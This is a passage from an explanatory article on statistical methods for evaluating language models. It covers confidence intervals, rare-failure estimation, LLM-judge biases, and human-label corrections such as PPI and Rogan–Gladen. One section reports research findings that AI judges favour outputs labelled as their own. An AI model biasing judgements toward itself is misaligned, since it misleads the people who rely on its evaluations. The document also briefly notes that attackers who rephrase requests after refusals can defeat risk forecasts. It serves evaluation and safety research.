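The source of a problem matters less when problems from the same source have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix bugs in 12 software projects, ρ was about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu predicted this from the published results of ten earlier systems, and found that results from three systems were nearly enough for the prediction.

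Clustered methods work badly with few sources because they cannot reliably estimate how much sources vary. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole sources, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Widening ordinary intervals by the design effect from the pilot raised coverage to between 93% and 98%, although coverage was as low as 76% for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The same approach could help an evaluator with only five raters, if an earlier study has measured how much raters vary in severity.

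### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. An evaluator can reduce this noise by collecting g answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. If m is now the number of prompts and k raters judge each answer,

variance of the mean = prompt variance/m + answer variance/(mg) + annotator variance/(mgk).

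Miller works through an example with marks of 0 and 1 and no annotator variance, in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The prompt variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, so averaging g answers per prompt multiplies the variance of the mean by (1 + 2/g)/3, compared with using one answer. Two answers reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Four times as many prompts would reduce it by three-quarters, so repeated answers make sense mainly when new prompts are scarce. The evaluator should average the answers to each prompt before calculating the standard error, because treating all the answers as independent makes the standard error too small.

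Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely next word, which changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose the chance of a correct answer to a true-or-false question varies evenly from one-third to 1 across questions. The average accuracy is then 2/3. At temperature zero, the model correctly answers every question where that chance is above one-half and gets the rest wrong, so its accuracy rises to 3/4.

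### Intervals for small samples

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the means of large samples are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the method often fails with fewer than a few hundred outputs. If raters accept 19 of 20 outputs, the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.05, although an acceptance rate cannot exceed 1. If they accept all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

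The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that this rate would produce, and it keeps the rates that are compatible with the data. With z = 1.96, it is

[ȳ + z²/(2m) ± (z/(2m)) × √(4mȳ(1 − ȳ) + z²)] / (1 + z²/m).

For 19 acceptances out of 20, ȳ = 0.95 and z² = 3.84. The numerator is 0.95 + 0.096 ± 0.049 × √(3.80 + 3.84), or 1.046 ± 0.135. Dividing by 1.192 gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.99.

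| Method | 19 of 20 accepted | 20 of 20 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.854 to 1.046 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.764 to 0.991 | 0.839 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.751 to 0.999 | 0.832 to 1 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.762 to 0.988 | 0.839 to 0.999 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval comes from a beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the number of acceptances and one plus the number of rejections.

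Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 outputs, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, as that method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

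All the intervals in the table assume independent judgements. In simulations with clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. A rough alternative is to divide the sample size by the design effect before using the Wilson formula, so 100 outputs with a design effect of 2 would count as 50.

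### Rare failures

A developer may care most about rare failures, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent trials is (1 − f)ᵐ. For large m, this chance is about 5% when f is 3/m, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to about 1,000 failures daily.

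This bound assumes that raters recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Raters may also flag harmless outputs by mistake. If they do this for one harmless output in 1,000, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 11 in 10,000, so someone should recheck every flagged output.

Estimating a low failure rate takes many more trials than bounding it. The standard error of a rate f estimated from m trials is √(f(1 − f)/m), which is about 1/√(mf) as a fraction of f. A standard error of 10% of f requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million trials if the rate is 1 in 10,000. A 95% margin of error of 10% of f would take nearly four million.

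#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing risky prompts more often than they occur in real use. The evaluator weights each failure by the prompt's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test, then averages over all trials. The weights correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is unbiased if every prompt that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

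Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about poisons, and the model fails on 10% of these and never on other prompts. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator runs 10,000 trials, half of them on poison prompts, and sees about 500 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 4% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million trials for the same precision.

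The method is much less reliable if the evaluator has misjudged which prompts can cause failures. If other prompts also fail once in 100,000 trials, the 5,000 trials on them will probably produce no failures, and the estimate will be slightly low. Occasionally a failure will occur with a weight of about 2, which adds 0.0002 to the estimate and triples it. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but a single evaluation could be far off.

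In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling to estimate how often random text would make each of three small language models choose a particular next word or word fragment. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They then tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion with about 65,000 runs. Their importance sampling methods used the model's internal calculations to find inputs that made that word or fragment more likely.

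They also tested a method that does not need to find any failures. It splits the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word, into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

The second method is unbiased only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that the estimates can be biased when activations do not follow a normal distribution. Importance sampling requires the probability of each input. Wu and Hilton generated their inputs from known probabilities, but nobody knows the exact probability that a user will type a given prompt. Evaluators with usage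 logs can instead calculate weights for broad categories of prompts.

#### Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that prompts differ in risk even when none has yet caused a failure. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

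score = −log(−log(elicitation probability)),

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts,

log(share of prompts above a given score) = a × score + b.

This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will score above −0.5, meaning it will cause a failure at least 19% of the time.

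Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

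The researchers mostly calculated elicitation probabilities directly from the model's probabilities for a specific harmful answer. If people had to judge the answers, 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would take a million judgements, as many as directly estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal would break this assumption, and the true risk could be higher than the forecast.

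## Why an automated judge's raw average is biased

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 for 1,000 comparisons by each of five current language models, a small fraction of what human ratings cost. At these prices, an evaluator can make the sampling error almost as small as they like. But a larger sample does not reduce the gap between p, the judge's expected score, and θ, the expected reference judgement.

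### How a judge's errors shift the average

Suppose that the reference judgement and the judge's verdict can each only be "correct" or "incorrect". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two probabilities. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it accepts an output the reference calls correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it rejects an output the reference calls incorrect. The judge therefore accepts a share q₁ of the correct outputs and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so

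p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁).

The first term is the share of outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. Neither term depends on the number of outputs, n, so scoring more outputs only makes the raw judge average a more precise estimate of p.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7:

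| True accuracy (θ) | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Raw judge average (p) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.030 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

The raw average overrates a weak model because the judge accepts some of its many wrong answers, and it underrates a strong model because most of the answers are correct and the judge rejects some of them. The bias changes sign at θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. At that point the judge still gets 15% of the outputs wrong, but the average is right because the two kinds of error cancel.

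Differences between models shrink as well. If the judge has the same q₁ and q₀ for models A and B, then

p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B).

The first factor is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here it is 0.6, so the true gap of 0.40 between the first and last rows shrinks to 0.24. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/J² times as many outputs, which is about 2.8 times here.

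The raw averages still rank the models correctly if J is positive and the judge has the same error rates on both. But suppose A and B are both 60% accurate, and A's mistakes are harder to spot. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model but rejects only 70% of A's wrong answers, compared with 90% of B's. A then scores 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 and B scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, so A leads by eight points even though the models are equally accurate.

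Misclassification does the most damage when evaluators count something rare. Let the positive label now be "unsafe", and suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs are unsafe. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 flags

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0109,

or about 1.1% of outputs, eleven times the true rate. Among 100,000 outputs, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 999 safe ones, so about 92% of the flags are false alarms. If the developer halved the true failure rate, the flagged rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%. A small drop in specificity, from 0.99 to 0.98, would nearly double it with no change in the model.

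### Random and systematic errors

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. If they are random, the judge may accept an output once and reject it the next time. Such errors bias an average of accept-or-reject verdicts, as they do with human raters, but an evaluator can reduce them by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If each verdict on every output independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time.

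Suppose instead that the judge is always right about 80% of outputs and always wrong about the other 20%. Its accuracy on a single pass is the same, but five passes produce the same mistakes five times.

Lukassen and colleagues provide evidence that most of the errors of current judges are of this second kind. They sent each of 972 prompts twice to five language models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, asking which of two answers was better. On general user questions, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts the second time, so majority voting could change at most that share. Yet they disagreed with the dataset's labels 20% to 28% of the time. The judges' true error rate is uncertain because some of those labels, which the dataset's makers collected for training, may be wrong.

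### Position, length and style

Researchers measure a judge's systematic errors by changing something that should not affect its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues altered the same prompts in 13,251 ways, for example by swapping the answers or adding an invented citation. They measured the share of verdicts that changed, then subtracted the share that change when the prompt is repeated unaltered. After this subtraction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

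Other effects have not faded. Padding the better answer with redundant text made all five 2026 models less likely to choose it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. The newer models also still reacted to emotional tone and citations. On maths and science questions, these changes in wording lowered their average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, were more biased. All eight models tested were affected by the position of the answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This drop may overstate the effect of tone alone, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear. It is also reasonable for a judge to count an invented citation against an answer.

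Formatting can matter more than position or length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five slightly older models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o chose markdown 10 percentage points more often than prose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 76 points more often. If two models gave equally good answers but only one used markdown, Gemini would give the formatted one a win rate of 88%, counting ties as half a win. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

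When Soumik's judges compared an answer with a padded version of it, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer one by 44 points and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12, though each figure comes from only about 50 pairs. Changing the judge can therefore change which model appears to improve when answers get longer.

Soumik found almost no position effect, even for GPT-4o, but his test was an easy case because it showed the judge two identical answers and allowed a tie. A judge that correctly calls identical answers a tie may still favour the first of two different answers of nearly equal quality.

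Evaluators can remove a judge's average preference for one position by presenting each pair in both orders. Length and style have no equally simple fix, because people also care about them, and evaluators need human judgements to know how much weight each deserves.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies. Choosing them often is not enough to show this bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models chose their own outputs more often largely because those outputs were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

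Part of that remainder may be confusion, since a judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. As a control, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took each question that a judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers 42%. The 23-point difference is a better estimate of self-preference than the original 65%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the effect that earlier methods had measured. Most of the judges were models from 2024.

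Newer models differ in whether they favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to answer 100 prompts and used two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Each model then compared its own answer with a similarly scored one, in both orders. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. This method cannot fully separate a preference for one's own answers from a preference for their style, because a judge that both likes and writes detailed answers would appear to favour itself.

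Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by asking ten models to judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. With labels added, the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Evaluators should therefore hide the models' names from the judge.

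### Errors that judges share

Some evaluators average the verdicts of several judges, hoping their errors will cancel. This works only if the judges make mistakes on different outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

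*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors in a panel of nine. The design effect for clustered judgements is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so the panel provides as much information as 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

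*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21 in its main panel of ten judges, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors. Adding judges raises the equivalent number of independent judges only towards a limit of one divided by the average correlation, which is 4.8 for a correlation of 0.21 and 2.6 for 0.391.

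Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a typed decision model. Lukassen and colleagues also found that the same prompts tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge.

Even a large effective number would describe only the panel's random error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that adding judges or reversing the order of answers does not remove a bias that all the judges share. In its data, judges' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Such judges would agree closely with one another but still differ from people.

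### Why high agreement does not rule out bias

Evaluators often justify a judge by reporting its agreement rate, r, the share of outputs where its verdict matches the reference. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections make up the remaining 1 − r. The bias in the judge's average is the share of wrong acceptances minus the share of wrong rejections, so it can range from zero, if the two are equally common, to 1 − r in either direction, if all the errors are of one kind.

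*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A is 70% accurate, model B is 60% accurate, and a judge agrees with the reference on 90% of each model's outputs. If the judge's only errors are rejecting correct outputs from A and accepting incorrect outputs from B, its average score is 60% for A and 70% for B.

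An agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only when two models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 percentage points here. The best models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to guarantee ranking them correctly.

This is a worst case. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model and J is positive, the expected order of the models is right even when agreement is low. The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models, and there is a specific reason to expect them to differ when the models are better than the judge.

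Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own answers, and suppose every model it evaluates is right wherever the judge is right. A model then differs from the judge only where the model is right and the judge is wrong. Each extra correct answer counts as an error, so

measured accuracy = 1 − (model's accuracy − judge's accuracy).

With a judge that is 80% accurate, the ranking is exactly reversed:

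| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 85% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% |

The judge's agreement rate is 80% in every row, so this rate gives no warning of the reversal.

Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, using GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, as the judge. They created a series of fictitious models by correcting more and more of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. The judge ranked these models in reverse order of accuracy. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten models that led a public MMLU ranking in July 2024. The order changed substantially but did not fully reverse.

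With more than two options, the effect is weaker because the judge and the model can choose different wrong answers. Suppose that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average Kim and colleagues found. Suppose also that the model is right on every question the judge gets right. A judge with 80% accuracy would then give a model with 85% accuracy a score of 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 89%, and a model with 95% accuracy a score of 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 83%. The better model still gets the lower score, although real models rarely get every question right that the judge does.

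Kim and colleagues observed the same tendency when they used leading models' answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models. These results apply to judges that rely on their own answers. A judge that can run a program or check a proof may recognise a correct answer it could not have produced.

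### Correlation across systems and across outputs

Evaluators also validate judges by checking whether they rank whole systems as people do. A judge can pass this test and still be poor at scoring individual outputs. Suppose its score for an output is the output's quality plus an independent random error. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 within a system and the error has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between score and quality across that system's outputs is 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. Averaging over 1,000 outputs per system reduces the error's standard deviation to 3/√1,000 = 0.09. If average quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between average score and average quality across systems is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.009) = 0.98.

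Chaganty and colleagues found this pattern in 2018, before language models were commonly used as judges. They studied ROUGE-L, a metric that compares an answer's words with those of a reference answer. Its average scores followed human judgements well across question-answering systems, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's individual answers was only 0.31.

The metric often penalised correct answers for their wording. One system defined onomatopoeia correctly as naming a thing by imitating its sound, but scored 0.23 out of 1 because the reference answer used different words. Another answer scored 1.0 because it repeated a mistake in the reference.

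In the published counts, people judged 1,100 of 1,455 distinct answers correct, or 76%. An evaluator that accepted every answer with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 would have accepted 285 of the correct answers and 19 of the 355 incorrect ones, giving it a sensitivity of 0.26 and a specificity of 0.95. It would have reported an accuracy of 21% instead of 76%.

A high correlation across past systems therefore gives limited assurance about a new one. Averaging removes the errors that vary from output to output, but not those that affect a whole system. If a new system gives correct answers in unusual words, ROUGE-L will give it low scores on almost every question, and a larger test set will not correct this.

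## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

If people label some of the outputs that an automated judge scores, the evaluator can measure the judge's average error and correct for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw m outputs at random from the population of interest. These form the calibration set.
2. Ask people for a reference judgement of each one, without showing them the judge's verdict.
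3. Run the judge on the calibration set and on n other outputs from the same population, with the same instructions throughout.
4. Combine the human labels and the judge's scores into a corrected estimate of θ.
5. Calculate an interval that includes the random error from both samples.

Several estimators can do the fourth step. To compare them, suppose that the judge accepts 69% of n = 10,000 outputs and that people label m = 200 others:

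| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Incorrect according to people | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The human labels alone give an estimate of 140/200 = 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.032. The average of the judge's 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of only 0.005, but it estimates p, not θ. A correction combines the precision of the judge's sample with the correct target of the human labels. It cannot remove the raters' own errors, because the target is still the reference judgement.

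### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average and subtracts the average error found in the calibration set. Let p̂ be the judge's average over the n outputs, c its average over the calibration set, and ȳ the average human label. Then

PPI estimate = p̂ − (c − ȳ) = 0.69 − (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.67.

Both p̂ and c have expected value p, and ȳ has expected value θ, so the expected estimate is p − (p − θ) = θ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any judge, even one that tosses a coin, as long as the two samples come from the same population.

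The judge's quality affects only the variance, which is

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's error)/m.

The judge's error is +1 for the 18 outputs it wrongly accepted, −1 for the 14 it wrongly rejected, and 0 for the other 168. This error has variance 32/200 − 0.02² = 0.160, compared with 0.210 for the human labels. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.69 × 0.31/10,000 + 0.160/200) = 0.029, slightly smaller than the 0.032 from human labels alone.

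PPI also works with scores that are not verdicts. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers using each classifier's confidence in its own answer as the score. A classifier that was overconfident by ten points on average would be overconfident in both samples, and the subtraction would remove the excess.

### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

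The PPI formula can also be written as ȳ + (p̂ − c), which starts from the human average, ȳ = 0.70. The judge accepted 72% of the calibration set (c) but only 69% of the larger sample (p̂). Since the judge tends to accept correct outputs, the 200 labelled outputs were probably slightly better than average by chance, and the human average is probably slightly too high. PPI lowers it by the full three points, to 0.67.

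That may be too much, because the judge's acceptance rate is only partly a sign of quality. A more general formula multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = ȳ + λ(p̂ − c).

This estimate is the human average when λ = 0 and the PPI estimate when λ = 1. For any fixed λ, it is unbiased because p̂ and c have the same expected value. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced this tuned version of PPI in *PPI++* (2023) because the original could be less precise than human labels alone when the judge was inaccurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same formula to evaluate automatic metrics.

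The best λ minimises the variance. Write Var(y) and Var(ŷ) for the variances of the human label and the judge's verdict, and Cov(y, ŷ) for their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of the estimate is

Var(y)/m + λ²Var(ŷ)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λCov(y, ŷ)/m.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = [n/(n + m)] × Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ).

In the example, the covariance is 126/200 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.126 and the judge's variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Their ratio is 0.625, and multiplying it by 10,000/10,200 gives λ* = 0.61. The PPI++ estimate is 0.70 + 0.61 × (0.69 − 0.72) = 0.68, with a standard error of 0.026.

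The weight λ matters more when the judge is worse. Suppose the judge accepted 80% of correct outputs and rejected 60% of incorrect ones. PPI would then have a standard error of 0.036, so ignoring the judge would be better. PPI++ would reduce λ to 0.38 and have a standard error of 0.030. In general, PPI improves on the human labels alone only if the covariance between the judge's labels and the human labels is more than about half the variance of the judge's labels.

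Chaganty and colleagues had proposed nearly the same estimator in 2018, using an older statistical idea, the control variate, which is a quantity with a known mean that is correlated with the one being estimated. They assumed that the metric's scores were free, so its population mean and variance were effectively known, which removes the factor n/(n + m). In the example, the larger sample's variance is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, so their weight is 0.126/0.2139 = 0.59 and the estimate is again 0.68. They proved that no unbiased estimator that uses the same labels and scores has a lower worst-case variance, given the variances and the correlation. They also showed that the judge has to score many outputs that people have not labelled, because if it scores only the calibration set, p̂ is unknown and the best estimate is the human average.

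#### Estimating the weight from the same labels

Nobody knows the covariance in advance. As *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out, PPI++ usually estimates it from the same human labels that supply ȳ. The weight then depends on the labels, so the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies.

Chaganty and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. In the example, their version of the estimator has a bias of about 0.001 and a standard error of 0.026. With 20 labels, the figures would be about 0.012 and 0.08. An evaluator can avoid this bias by splitting the calibration set in half, applying the weight calculated from each half to the other half, and averaging the two estimates, although this makes the weight noisier.

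### Replacing each score with its expected human label

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the efficient influence function (EIF) to find the estimator with the lowest variance in large samples. The EIF is a formula for how much each observation should move the best possible estimate.

The EIF estimator first converts each judge score into the human label that people would give on average to outputs with that score. In the calibration set, people called 126/144 = 87.5% of accepted outputs correct and 14/56 = 25% of rejected ones. The judge accepted 7,044 of all 10,200 outputs, or 69.06%, so the average converted score is

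0.6906 × 0.875 + 0.3094 × 0.25 = 0.68.

The estimator then adds the average difference between the human labels and the converted scores in the calibration set. This difference is zero here, because the conversion uses the calibration set's own averages.

The result matches PPI++ exactly. With only two possible scores, a straight line passes through both averages. Its slope, 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625, is the ratio of covariance to variance that PPI++ uses. Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the data most probable, has the same large-sample variance.

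With more than two scores, the estimators can differ. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gives scores of 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and a human rating that varies around a different average for each score. If those averages are 1, 2 and 6, PPI treats the judge's 3 as a human 3, while PPI++ fits a line that predicts human ratings of 0.5, 3 and 5.5 for the three scores. The EIF estimator fits each average separately. If the human ratings have a variance of 1 around these averages and the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs, the standard error is 22% larger for PPI++ than for the EIF estimator, and 73% larger for PPI.

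All three estimators target θ even if the relation they use between the judge's score and the human label is wrong. PPI is most precise when the judge's score equals the expected human label, and PPI++ when the expected human label is a linear function of the score. The EIF estimator can fit a curved relation, but it needs enough human labels at each score to estimate the curve.

### Solving for accuracy from the error rates

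The Rogan–Gladen estimator comes from epidemiology, where it corrects the results of imperfect screening tests. It starts from the equation for the judge's expected score, p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), and solves for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The calibration set gives a sensitivity of q₁ = 126/140 = 0.9 and a specificity of q₀ = 42/60 = 0.7. The estimate is therefore (0.69 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.65.

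Lee and colleagues use this estimator and give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the calibration set, and J is Youden's J. With the example's numbers, this is

(0.00002 + 0.00043 + 0.00027)/0.36 = 0.0020,

for a standard error of 0.045. The largest term comes from the specificity, because only 60 outputs were available to measure it.

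This is the noisiest of the four estimates for two reasons. First, the judge's errors shrink differences in accuracy. The formula undoes this by dividing by J = 0.6, which also increases the error in the numerator from about 0.027 to 0.045. Second, the estimator uses the human labels only to measure how accurate the judge is. It does not use the fact that people marked 70% of a random sample as correct, which is direct evidence about θ.

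| Estimate of θ | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge average | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Human labels alone | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| PPI | 0.67 | 0.029 | 0.61 to 0.73 |
| PPI++ and EIF | 0.68 | 0.026 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.56 to 0.74 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is also slightly biased in small samples, because it divides by an estimated quantity. The bias here is about −0.002, according to an approximation by Lee and colleagues. The estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the judge had accepted only 20% of the 10,000 outputs, the formula would give −0.17, which would suggest either an unlucky calibration set or error rates that no longer apply.

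Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI. For Rogan–Gladen the average was 0.76 to 0.96, which is useless because it covers almost the whole scale.

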